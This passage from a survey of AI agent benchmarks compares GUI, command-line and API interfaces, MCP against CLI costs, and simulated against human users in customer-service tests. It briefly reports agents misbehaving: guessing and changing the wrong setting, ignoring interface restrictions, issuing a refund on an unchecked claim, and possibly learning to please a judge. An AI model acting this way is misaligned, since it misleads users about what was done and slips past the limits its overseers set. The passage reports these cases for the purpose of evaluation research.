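A simulation can avoid these gaps if it stores state and produces faults, as ComplexMCP does with its injected network errors. How it handles time also matters. *ARE* (2025), which describes the software behind Gaia2, contrasts that software with Vending-Bench, a simulated business in which time moves only when the agent acts. Slow reasoning can't cause an agent to miss a deadline in such an environment.

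A check of the customer's final balance, like ComplexMCP's scoring, would miss a second charge that the agent later refunded. To catch that charge, the test needs a record of every action that took effect, like the one Li used.

The shop could turn an ordinary refund test into a matched comparison by running it against three versions of a simulated billing service that records each refund. The first version confirms the refund normally, the second issues the refund but drops the confirmation, and the third issues the refund two minutes after the timeout. The agent passes if the record shows exactly one refund in each version.

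## Screens, command lines and structured calls

The shop's agent could issue the same refund through the billing service's API, from a command line (CLI) or on the billing website (GUI). These interfaces differ in what the agent sees, what it can do and how it learns whether an action worked. As a result, a weaker model with a suitable interface sometimes outperforms a stronger model without one.

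### One task through three interfaces

In one task from *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to add three empty tracks to a project in the audio editor Audacity, name them "Drums", "Bass" and "Synth" from top to bottom, and save the project. The experiment covered only the GUI and the CLI, so the API column shows a hypothetical equivalent.

| | GUI | CLI | API |
|---|---|---|---|
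| What the agent sees | A screenshot of the Audacity window | Text, such as a command's help page or a list of tracks | Tool definitions and the data that earlier calls returned |
| What it does | Adds a track through the Tracks menu, opens that track's own menu, chooses "Name", types "Drums" and presses Enter; does the same for the other two tracks, then presses Ctrl+S | Runs a command that adds a named track three times, then a save command | Calls a function such as "add_track" three times, with the name and position as parameters, then "save_project" |
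| How it learns whether it worked | Looks at the next screenshot | Reads the command's output or lists the tracks again | Reads the returned record or error message |

The GUI route takes 22 actions, counting every click, text entry and key press, and the CLI route takes four. If each action independently succeeded 99% of the time and the agent never fixed a mistake, it would finish 80% of the time through the GUI and 96% through the CLI. In practice, an agent can often correct a misclick, but a command that doesn't exist will fail every time.

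A failure may also not show in a screenshot. In another Audacity task, a GUI agent created three labels correctly, opened the export window and reported the task complete, but the exported file did not exist. Other errors are visible but tiny, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge 120 completed runs. A language model's judgments from screenshots matched the human judgments on 95 runs, while those of a program that read the application's stored data matched on 113. A GUI agent probably has the same difficulty as the language model when it checks its own work.

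### A matched comparison on 440 desktop tasks

Zhou and colleagues compared GUI and CLI agents on 440 tasks in 18 applications, including Audacity, the LibreOffice programs, the 3D-design program FreeCAD and the Chrome browser. Both received the same request and starting files, and had to pass the same automatic checks of the final state. Most of the tasks came from OpenComputer. The researchers rewrote them to describe the desired result instead of a series of menu choices, and removed tasks that made sense in only one interface.

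The rewriting did not make every request neutral between interfaces. One task asked the agent to change named entries in Zoom's settings file, so a GUI agent would have to work out which menus and switches correspond to those entries.

The restrictions on the agents matter for interpreting the results. GUI agents could click, drag, scroll and type, but could not open a terminal. CLI agents had to make every change through a set of commands prepared for each application, taken from the open-source project CLI-Anything. They could read files, but could not edit them directly or write a Python script to change them. Their prompt included an instruction to declare the task infeasible if no command could do the job.

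A coding agent normally has much more freedom at the command line, because it can write its own program when no ready-made command exists. The experiment therefore measures how well agents work with a fixed set of commands, and probably understates what they can do with an unrestricted terminal.

| Model | GUI success rate | CLI success rate | GUI time per task | CLI time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
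| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Not tested | 48.2% | Not tested | 188 s |

The best GUI agent scored 59.1% and the best CLI agent 48.2%, even though the CLI agent ran on the newer and stronger model. The three models tested with both interfaces scored 24 to 35 percentage points higher through the GUI. With 440 tasks, these gaps are far too large to be due to chance. But the harness also differed, since the CLI agents ran in a coding harness, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

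GPT-5.5 succeeded twice as often as GPT-5.4 with the same set of commands. Many of the tasks GPT-5.4 failed were therefore possible, so missing commands can't be the only reason it did so badly.

CLI agents took less time per attempt but failed more often. Dividing average time by success rate gives the time spent per completed task. For GPT-5.4, this is about 770 seconds through the GUI and 1,050 through the CLI. For GPT-5.5, it is 390 seconds through the CLI, so the CLI saves time only when the agent can use it well.

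The CLI agent's success rate varied more with the kind of work than the GUI agent's did. GPT-5.4, using the GUI, ranged from 42.9% with the note-taking and reference programs to 88.2% on the web. GPT-5.5, using the CLI, ranged from 9.8% for graphics debugging to 100% in a game-development program. Some of these groups are small. On the web, for example, the GUI agent succeeded 15 times out of 17 and the CLI agent 6 times out of 17.

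Whether a task looks visual is a poor guide to which interface suits it. In one task, agents had to create a four-page diagram of a software system. Every CLI agent completed it because the file stores a diagram as a list of shapes and connections, which commands can add directly. Every GUI agent failed, and the runs that Zhou and colleagues describe reached the step limit with most of the diagram missing. When agents had to add four chapter labels to an Audacity project, every GUI agent succeeded, but every CLI agent failed because the commands did not reliably write labels to the project file.

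### Finding the control and finding the command

Zhou and colleagues examined 80 failed runs from the best GUI agent and 80 from the best CLI agent, and assigned each run a main cause. In 31 of the GUI runs, GPT-5.4 did not find the right menu, window or setting. In the other 49, it carried out the procedure wrongly, for example by doing steps in the wrong order, skipping a confirmation or stopping too early. For GPT-5.5 in the CLI, 75 of the 80 failures came from commands that were missing or did not work as documented.

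The remaining CLI failures came from wrong guesses about an application's defaults. In one FreeCAD task, the agent had to add a sphere and label it "Planet". A person using the GUI would get an object with the internal name "Sphere" and then change its visible label. The CLI agent used "Planet" as the internal name too, so the checks found no "Sphere". The drawing might look right to the user, but any script that refers to the object by its default name would break.

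Missing commands can also lead an agent to guess. The CLI agent was asked to change Audacity's default sample format but had no command for the program's preferences. It changed a setting with a similar name instead, leaving the default sample format as it was. Declaring the task infeasible would have been safer, because the user would have known that the setting still needed changing.

GUI failures can come from a lack of knowledge or from poor execution. An agent may not know which menu contains a setting, or it may know what to click but pick the wrong place on the screen (a visual grounding error). To test how much knowledge mattered, Zhou and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on 176 tasks with step-by-step instructions. For the three audio tracks, the instructions gave the menu path for adding a track, the arrow to click for renaming it and the keys for saving.

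The success rate rose from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one more task out of 176. The average time fell by 21%, from 397 to 315 seconds. The instructions saved the agent some exploring but did not remove the main causes of failure. The agent still had to find each element on the screen, keep track of what it had done and finish a long sequence without a serious mistake.

### Adding the missing commands

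To measure the effect of missing commands, Zhou and colleagues first calculated command coverage, the share of scoring checks that the commands could reliably satisfy. Coverage was 37.6%. The success rate can be higher because it is a share of tasks, while coverage is a share of checks.

They then had GPT-5.5 repair the commands. The model matched each check to the relevant code, added or fixed commands, tested them against the real checks and updated the documentation. The researchers approved each stage before the next began. After the repairs, coverage was 100%. GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, above the best GUI agent's 59.1%, and its average time fell to 163 seconds.

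Zhou and colleagues stress that this result is optimistic, because whoever repaired the commands could see exactly what the test would check. A company building commands for an agent doesn't have a list of everything users will ask for, so its commands would not cover some requests.

The repairs helped most where coverage had been worst. Success with the note-taking and reference programs rose from 22.4% to 81.6%, and success in graphics debugging from 9.8% to 48.8%. The overall gain was much smaller than the failure analysis would suggest. If missing or faulty commands had been the only problem in 94% of failures, fixing them all would have raised the success rate to about 97%, but the actual gain was equivalent to two fifths of the failures. An agent with the right commands still has to find them, combine them and check the result.

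The repairs made no difference on the web tasks, where the CLI agent's success rate stayed at 35.3%, compared with 88.2% for the GUI agent. Success fell in two groups, from 25 to 22 of 39 document tasks and from 17 to 15 of 36 spreadsheet tasks. These declines could be due to chance, but they show that adding commands does not reliably help.

Before a run, a team can check whether a command tool covers a task by listing the changes the task requires and testing a command for each. Reading the documentation is not enough. In one FreeCAD task, the command tool crashed because it tried to read an ordinary FreeCAD file as if it were in the tool's own format, so the agent could not rename the objects in the file.

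### Why other comparisons disagree

Wei and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 343 OpenComputer tasks in 14 applications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 73.0% of them through the GUI and 67.2% through the CLI. Chance could explain part of this gap of about 6 points, which is much smaller than the 24-point gap Zhou and colleagues found for the same model. The CLI agent took 141 seconds per task, compared with 622 for the GUI agent.

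Both experiments used commands from CLI-Anything, but Wei and colleagues also let the CLI agent write Bash and Python scripts, so it could work around missing commands, and they removed applications whose tasks were unsuitable for a terminal. Either difference could have narrowed the gap, but neither experiment varied them separately.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the GUI Paradigm*, tested agents on Android phones. Their CLI agents never saw the screen and used a developer tool called ADB, which gives text access to a phone's files, databases and services. On AndroidWorld, an existing benchmark of 116 phone tasks, the best CLI agent succeeded 71.8% of the time, about as often as the best GUI agent they ran (69.3%). On MobileWorld, which has longer tasks that more often involve several apps, the CLI agent led 51.9% to 43.2%.

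The researchers argue that such benchmarks favour GUI agents because the benchmarks' designers chose tasks that people can do by tapping. They therefore added 45 kinds of task that suit the command line, such as deleting every installer file in a folder, finding the three largest categories of spending, or checking whether anyone sent a text during the user's meetings. CLI agents succeeded on 60.7% to 68.9% of these tasks and GUI agents on 22.2% to 33.3%.

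This is good evidence that some phone tasks are much easier with commands, but the size of the lead is hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues made sure that every added task had a working command-line solution. Also, no model was tested with both interfaces. The CLI agents included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.3 Codex, while the GUI agents used open models with 8 or 32 billion parameters, so part of the lead may come from the models rather than the interface.

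In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (November 2026), Aggarwal and Welleck gave the same model the same operations through a GUI and through a text API. The tasks came from four research competitions, which involved finding a route through a 3D building, reaching a destination with a guide's help, marking parts of objects in a 3D scan, and marking moving objects in a video. With the GUI, the model scored 1.3 and 1.4 points higher in two competitions and 1.2 and 4.0 points lower in the other two.

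Both versions offered the same operations, so missing commands could not have affected this result. But Aggarwal and Welleck built the on-screen software for these tasks, with only the controls the agent needed and none of the clutter of an ordinary office program. The small gaps show that a capable model loses little by looking and clicking when the controls suit the task. It may lose more in an old accounting system with hundreds of menus.

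| Comparison | Choice of tasks | What the CLI or API agent could use | Same model on both sides? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, original commands | Suited to both interfaces | Incomplete set of commands | Yes, three models | GUI ahead by 24 to 35 points |
| Zhou and colleagues, repaired commands | Same tasks | Commands built to satisfy the checks | No | CLI ahead by 10 points |
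| Wei and colleagues | Applications that suit a terminal | Commands, Bash and Python | Yes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GUI ahead by 6 points |
| Gu and colleagues, added tasks | Chosen to favour the CLI | Text access to the phone | No | CLI ahead by 27 to 47 points |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | Navigation and marking objects | The same operations as the GUI | Yes | Within 4 points |

The results are mostly consistent after accounting for command coverage, permitted actions and the choice of tasks. The GUI had its largest lead where CLI agents lacked some commands and couldn't work around the gaps. Its lead was small where CLI agents could write scripts, and neither interface led consistently where both offered the same operations. The CLI had its largest lead on tasks chosen to suit it. Interface type alone is therefore a weak predictor of failure, and a team would learn more by checking whether the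 interface offers every action the task needs.

Other differences can easily confound these comparisons. *ASIL* (2026) proposes replacing screenshots and clicks with structured data and actions. In its main experiment, the agents using this structured interface got hints based on the scoring checks, while the GUI agents saw only the task. The paper acknowledges that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the interface, and adds others in which neither group gets hints.

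### How much better agents have become at using screens

In early 2025, agents performed far worse when they could work only through the screen. *Programming with Pixels* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) tested five models on 300 programming tasks in Visual Studio Code, a code editor. With only the screen, mouse and keyboard, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 10.2%. When it could also call functions that edited files and ran commands, it averaged 46.8%. The other four models also improved.

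Many of the failures were visual grounding errors. One agent tried to click the settings icon but missed it. Another typed "50" into the settings page's search bar instead of the intended field. Agents also misplaced text, indented code incorrectly, and repeated actions that had already failed.

Some tasks failed because the agent did not use the editor's own features. Claude never succeeded at renaming a symbol throughout a program until the prompt included an instruction to use the editor's renaming tool. With that instruction, it succeeded half the time. Aggarwal and Welleck also tested adding functions that each carried out a fixed sequence of clicks and key presses. On a task that involved recreating web pages from pictures, these functions raised Claude's score from 48.1% to 79.5%, even though Claude could have performed each sequence itself.

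Screen control has since improved considerably. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) report that the gap between GUI-only and API-assisted work has narrowed with successive Claude models. They also cite ApprenticeBench, a 2026 benchmark from the company NeoCognition, on which the strongest agents did at least as well through GUIs as through APIs. This is consistent with the small gaps they measured themselves, although an API can also do worse simply because it offers fewer actions.

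The most widely cited measure of this progress is OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026) describes the current version, OSWorld-Verified, as a corrected release with 369 tasks. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original 2024 study, and several models reached or passed that level in the first half of 2026. Wei and colleagues list OSWorld-Verified scores of 75.0% for GPT-5.4, 73.1% for Kimi K2.6 and 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is approximate because the human figure predates the corrections.

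Dong (2026) reports in *OSWorld-Pro* that Claude Opus 5 had reached 83.4% on OSWorld by September 2026. Dong divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and scored the intermediate steps as well as the final result. Opus 5 scored 75.7% by this measure. Across models, the main problems Dong found still included mistaken clicks and actions that did not serve the current subgoal.

A high OSWorld score doesn't guarantee that an agent can use other software. On the full OpenComputer benchmark, which has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, GPT-5.4 scored 68.3%, not far below its OSWorld result. But the small model GUI-OWL-1.5-8B scored 5.7%, compared with 52.3% on OSWorld, and EvoCUA-8B scored 10.9%, compared with 46.1%.

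OSWorld is also an unreliable measure of GUI skill, because a model can raise its score just by getting better at writing scripts. Epoch AI found that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that agents can complete another 30% by replacing much of the intended GUI work with terminal commands and Python scripts.

Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks contain errors serious enough to invalidate them, and that many others have somewhat ambiguous instructions. A difference of a few points between two models could come from any of these sources, or from changes to the tasks.

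One response has been to make the tasks longer. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes a separate benchmark of 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Yet *Learn from Move* (2026) questions how well longer tasks test GUI skill when another interface can make the same work much simpler. For example, a task that requires 200 clicks may need only one short script.

Agents can also be sensitive to details within one type of interface. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (2026) kept the model, Qwen3.8 Flash Next, fixed and changed only the format it had to use for its actions. The model did worse in the new format. One problem was that it sometimes sent screen coordinates as lists instead of the whole numbers the format required. A harness update could therefore make a GUI agent less reliable even if the software on the screen stayed the same.

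### Agents with more than one interface

Outside experiments, an agent can use more than one interface. It could run a script to rename a hundred files and then look at the screen to check a slide's layout. *Learn from Move* notes that two earlier projects, CoAct-1 and OSWorld-MCP, found benefits from combining GUI actions with programmatic tools.

To benefit from a second interface, an agent has to know when to switch. In *CUA-Universe*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 4,923 successful runs that mixed GUI and CLI actions. The runs used commands for precise or repetitive work and the screen for anything that depended on layout. On 160 new tasks that offered both interfaces, the model succeeded about three times as often as before training and used 60% fewer tokens.

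That result depends on a language model's judgement of each run, and the same judge had selected the successful runs for training. The trained model may therefore have learned partly to produce work that this judge rates as successful.

Shi and colleagues also report a gain of 16.8 points on OSWorld over working through the GUI alone, with 57% fewer steps. But scripts can complete many OSWorld tasks, so an agent could improve there just by learning to write them. On OSWorld-MCP, where the model had to use a kind of tool it had not seen in training, the gain was 7.8 points.

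Gu and colleagues added four structured tools to the command line used by phone agents, for querying databases and for finding, reading and writing files. The tools raised GPT-5.3 Codex's success rate on AndroidWorld by 11.8 points in one harness and 14.3 in another. They handled quotation marks and special characters, which the model often got wrong when it wrote commands itself.

For the other models, the effect ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.2. The largest loss was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, which went from 67.5% to 66.1%, a drop well within the variation between runs. The tools also made Claude Opus 4.7 about 3% more expensive to run without changing its success rate. These tools only wrapped actions that the agent could already take, so they were of little use to a model that rarely got the commands wrong.

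The interface can affect how large a mistake is as well as how likely it is. An agent that deletes installer files through the screen may tap the wrong file and lose only that one. A single command can delete the right files almost instantly, or every file in the folder if the agent gets the pattern wrong. But the agent can also use a command to list the matching files first, and that list is easier to check than a long scrolling screen. The success rates in these experiments don't show which interface leads to more damage.

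### MCP tools and ordinary commands

An agent can also reach the same service through either structured calls or the command line. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, August 2026) compared GitHub's MCP server, which offers 44 tools, with GitHub's command-line program. Every agent had to find an issue in a code repository, create a branch, apply a supplied change, commit it, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. The researchers checked the result in the repository instead of relying on the agent's report.

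One study tested whether MCP costs more than a command-line interface (CLI), since the harness has to send MCP tool definitions with every request. It used five models and seven harnesses, though not in every combination. In 13 pairs that differed only in the interface, the MCP run cost between 0.43 and 29 times as much as the CLI run. The main experiment ran each tested combination once, so an unusually long run could distort a ratio. The range is too wide to support a single figure for the cost of MCP.

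The harness had a clearer effect. Two minimal harnesses that do not support MCP completed the task in every run and cost 5 to 28 times less than the other five, even when those five also used only the command line. One small model completed the task in every harness, but its cost varied between them by a factor of 139.

Failures were equally common with MCP and the CLI, which is plausible given that both interfaces covered all six operations. But failed runs cost more with MCP, where they accounted for 12.9% of spending, compared with 2.2% for the CLI. Across the whole experiment, the median failed run used more than twice as many input tokens as the median successful one.

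Agents also frequently ignored the interface they were supposed to use. Alier Forment and colleagues blocked agents in the MCP condition from logging in through the command line, and recorded which tools each agent called. Zhou and colleagues enforced their restrictions through the prompt, which is a weaker safeguard. If some of their CLI agents edited files directly despite the rules, the reported success rate would be higher than agents could achieve with the commands alone.

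Even in a careful comparison, a setup error can look like a weakness of the interface. In one MCP configuration, a mistake in a settings file sent the server the name of a password variable instead of the password, so GitHub rejected every call. The run looked like an ordinary partial failure, and only the agent's closing message mentioned the variable. With that run included, more than 40% of MCP spending was lost to failures. After the researchers corrected the file, the agent completed the task with MCP tools in all three repeat runs.

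## Working with users, real and simulated

The shop's agent needs some facts that only the customer knows, whichever interface it uses. A tool returns a stored record in a fixed format, but a customer may forget a detail, get it wrong, change their mind or ask for something the shop doesn't allow. Sometimes the customer also has to do part of the work. In most tests of such conversations, a language model called a user simulator plays the customer, so the scores depend on the simulator as well as the agent.

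### What a user adds to a task

Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, tested agents on 97 banking tasks in which the agent has to find the bank's rules in a collection of 698 documents. Their examples show several ways in which a customer can complicate simple work:

- A fact arrives late. The agent freezes three debit cards, and the customer then mentions finding one of them in a jacket pocket.
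- A request conflicts with policy. A customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it.
- Two requests get in each other's way. A customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is open.
- A statement is false. The bank's system lists a dispute as under review, but the customer says the bank has approved it and asks for the money.

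The best agent, which used GPT-5.2, succeeded on 25.5% of attempts. The documents caused much of the difficulty, since no model scored above 40% even with the right documents already in its context. When a language model sorted the failures by cause, about 4% came from trusting a customer's false statement and about 5% from doing things in the wrong order. Another 23% came from inefficient searching or from guessing what an unclear request meant. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards.

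An agent can check some of what a customer says against records, but it has to ask for information that no record holds, such as which of two shirts the customer wants to return. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) describes an airline conversation in which the customer said that the airline had cancelled the flight. The agent cancelled the reservation and refunded $124 without looking up the flight's status, although the reservation did not qualify.

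### How τ-bench works

Yao and colleagues' τ-bench has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In each task, a simulator plays the customer, following instructions that describe the customer's identity, goal and knowledge. The agent doesn't see these instructions, so it has to find out what the customer wants through conversation. The simulator ends the conversation when it judges that the customer's goal has been met.

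A program, not the simulator, scores the final database and the agent's replies. But the simulator controls what the agent learns, when the agent learns it and when the conversation ends. In one conversation, the simulator approved a change to an order and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent failed because it never got a turn to make the change.

A detail in the instructions can also fail to reach the agent. In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange earbuds for the cheapest suitable pair among the other items in the same order. When a person played this customer, the agent chose the cheapest suitable pair in the whole catalogue instead. The exchange went through without an error, but the customer got the wrong earbuds.

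### When the user has to act

In τ-bench, only the agent can change the environment. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company's support desk with dual control, where both the agent and the user can change the shared environment. The agent has 13 tools for reading and changing customer accounts, and the simulated user has 30 for checking and adjusting a phone.

Suppose a customer has no mobile data abroad. The agent can switch on roaming for the account, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode. The paper models this as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, in which each player sees and changes only part of the state:

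S_world = S_agent × S_user

Here S_agent is the company's database and S_user is the phone. The agent can't read S_user, so it has to ask the customer what the screen shows, interpret the answer and explain what to press. The task succeeds if the phone works at the end.

Barres and colleagues built the tasks by combining small faults, each with a function that creates it, a function that fixes it and a check that the fix worked. From 2,285 combinations they chose 114 tasks with two to nine faults. They then compared the normal test with a version that had no user, in which the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself.

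Having to guide a user lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini. GPT-4.1 succeeded 34% of the time with a user, which implies that it failed about half the tasks even when working alone.

The difficulty of giving instructions is only one possible cause of the drop. The agent working alone knew the whole problem and the criteria for success from the start, and there was no simulated user to make mistakes. Reviewers found serious simulator errors in 3 of 50 telephone conversations, which could account for a few points of the drop. Success rose when Barres and colleagues gave the agent the full list of steps but kept the user, so part of the difficulty was working out what to do.

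The simulated user's personality also affected how well agents did. Agents generally did better with a patient office administrator than with a retired librarian who found technology overwhelming. A simulated user with no described personality was about as hard to help as the librarian, or harder, so leaving out the personality does not produce an easy or average user.

These models are now old. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, reports telephone-support success rates of 98.2% for GLM-5.2 and 96.2% for the largest Qwen3.5 model it tested, although Kimi K3 reached only 67.0%. If an agent succeeds 98% of the time, problems working with the user can account for at most two points of failure, so dual control no longer lowers the best models' scores much on this test. However, the simulated user still mostly does what the agent asks, and a real customer may not.

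### Asking a question and using the answer

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, July 2026) tests whether agents consult the user when they need to. Its 516 tasks involve nine simulated everyday applications, including shopping, email and payments. The researchers took tasks that an agent could complete alone and changed them to require information or a decision that only the user can provide. The request may be ambiguous or impossible, or it may require the user's approval. For example, when a user asks to swap a shirt for a larger size, they may have bought several shirts, the larger size may have sold out, or its price may have risen.

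The best agent, using Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of tasks. Chen and colleagues identified five common failures, which the table illustrates using the shirt as an example.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't notice that it needs to ask | It returns the first shirt it finds |
| It notices the problem but makes up an answer | It finds that the size has sold out and decides that the user would accept another colour |
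| It asks a poor question | It asks whether there is a problem with the order but doesn't mention that there are two shirts |
| It gets a good answer but forgets the original request | It returns the right shirt but never orders the larger one |
| It asks several questions and mixes up the answers | It treats a "yes" to the return as approval of the higher price |

They do not report how common each failure was. In failed runs, agents asked only 37% to 40% of the necessary questions, and more than half of the questions they asked were unnecessary. In successful runs, they asked all the necessary questions and few others. Asking more often did not reliably help, so an instruction to "ask if unsure" may only produce more questions.

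*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which gives agents the same computer tasks for different users, recorded whether each user requirement came up in the conversation and whether the agent met it. Most of the requirements that agents failed to meet had already come up. A team that counts only the questions an agent didn't ask would overlook these failures.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the difficulty came from the conversation. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% of tasks normally, 78.1% when its prompt contained everything the user knew, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer. The first two figures are not exactly comparable, because in the normal setting the agent also had to ask every necessary question to succeed, but this can explain little of such a large difference. The same tasks without the added gaps had a success rate of 85.3%.

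Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 50% to 62% of tasks with one kind of gap and 35.7% of tasks with two or three kinds. If each gap independently caused failure about 43% of the time, we would expect a success rate of about 32% on tasks with several kinds. These tasks therefore seem harder mainly because they contain more gaps, and a team could roughly estimate the risk by counting how many times a request will need the user's input.

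### One agent, seven simulated users

If a simulator can change how hard a task is, swapping it should change the agent's score. Jain and Sandhu (2026) tested this in September in *UserProxyBench*, keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent and using seven different models as the user. The agent attempted the same 375 tasks once with each simulator: 114 in telephone support, 50 in airline service, 114 in retail and 97 in banking.

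The researchers also checked whether each simulator followed its instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task, such as not inventing facts, and later graded the conversations against them. A conversation passes only if the simulator meets every criterion that applies. With N conversations, the fidelity score is

UFS = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ 1{criterion j met in conversation i}

where the indicator is 1 if the simulator met the criterion and 0 if it did not. A single breach therefore makes the whole product zero. The table gives averages that weight the four domains equally.

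| Simulator | GPT-5.5's success rate | Conversations without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% |

The agent's success rate (its mean reward) ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, although the agent itself did not change. Each mean has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the 15-point range but could explain many of the smaller gaps. The range was widest for the shop, from 58.8% to 88.6%, and narrowest for banking, from 41.2% to 45.8%.

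The simulator broke at least one of its instructions in 24.4% of the successful conversations, so a high success rate did not mean that it had behaved properly. In telephone support, GPT-5.5 succeeded 94.7% of the time whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1 mini simulated the user, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in only 47.4% of those conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1 mini.

The most common breach of the simulator's instructions was giving information before the agent asked for it. One simulated customer, for example, opened with a name and phone number. Jain and Sandhu recorded 480 such failures and 134 in which the simulator departed from its goal, for instance by stopping too soon. Departing from the goal lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 51.5 points. Early disclosure lowered it by only 4.3 points, and in some groups of tasks the success rate was higher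 when the simulator disclosed information early.

The score hardly changes because it depends only on the task's final state. If the customer volunteers their phone number, GPT-5.5 skips a question it would otherwise usually ask, then looks up the account and fixes the problem as before. Among successful conversations, those with early disclosure had on average 1.06 fewer tool calls and 0.26 fewer questions from the agent.

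That missing work is part of what the test should measure. An agent that never asks for the phone number would fail if the customer waits to be asked, but could pass if the customer volunteers it. The effect on GPT-5.5's score may therefore be small because GPT-5.5 reliably asks. A weaker agent could gain more from a talkative simulator, but Jain and Sandhu did not test a second agent.

The breach rate is also uncertain. The same model wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, and only one person checked a sample of its work. A separate program found 54 telephone conversations in which the simulator had not carried out a required action on the phone, and the grader had found no breach in 23 of them. One simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never changed the setting.

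The experiment tested only one agent, so it can't show whether a different simulator would change which agent scores highest. The Japanese results suggest that it might. *J-tau* compares its own scores with those on SEATau, another Japanese version that gives the simulator a different prompt. On shop tasks, gpt-oss-120b beat Kimi K3 by 75.7% to 49.1% on *J-tau*, but Kimi K3 led by 69.0% to 62.9% on SEATau. Other differences between the two versions may have contributed to this reversal.

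### Replacing the simulator with people

A simulated user can follow its instructions and still behave unlike a real customer. Real customers lose patience, misread questions, and often give their name before anyone asks. Two research groups therefore gave τ-bench's customer instructions to people and had them talk to the agent.

| | *Lost in Simulation* | *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 340 in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria | 451, mostly English speakers in the US |
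| Tasks | 18 from the shop | All 165 from the shop and airline |
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Success with people | 45.2% (US participants) | 63.6% |
| Success with simulators | 50%, because of how the tasks were chosen | Up to 77.8%, depending on the simulator |

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero to five successful runs. The simulated customer understated success on the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed every simulated run but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the US. It overstated success on moderately hard tasks, where the agent succeeded 60% of the time in simulation but 39.0% with people.

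Part of the error on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. A task that fails five times in a row may succeed on the next attempt, even with the same simulator, because some of those failures were bad luck. The selection can't explain the drop on moderately hard tasks, since the agent averaged 67.8% over all the shop tasks and luck would tend to push the rate up towards that average. But each level had only three tasks, so one unusual task could have had a large effect.

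Success rates also differed between groups of people, which the average didn't show. In the US, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI, and was largest among people aged 55 and over. Differences between countries were smaller and could have been due to chance. Testing with a single simulated customer can't show whether an agent serves one group worse than another.

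*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 31 simulators, using a newer agent. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent look better than it did with people. The highest rate, 77.8%, overstates the typical error because it is the most extreme of many results. Four models that their developers had trained specifically to imitate users or people made the agent look worse, probably because they followed the task instructions poorly.

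The simulators' behaviour may explain why they were usually easier to serve. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and only 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. Simulators also tended to fill their messages with names, email addresses and order numbers, whereas a real customer might ask for help with a return "under Sarah" and leave the agent to find the rest.

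Making a simulator more like a person did not necessarily make its results more accurate. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their findings to rewrite one simulator's prompt, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its success rates matched people's less well. The test covered only 50 tasks, so a better prompt might still work.

People also disagreed with the automatic scoring. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. A customer may not notice that the agent exchanged the wrong item, and the program may reject a good solution that its designers did not foresee. Some τ-bench tasks also have known errors. An agent's failure rate therefore depends partly on whether failure is defined as an incorrect database state or a dissatisfied customer.

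### Who causes the failures

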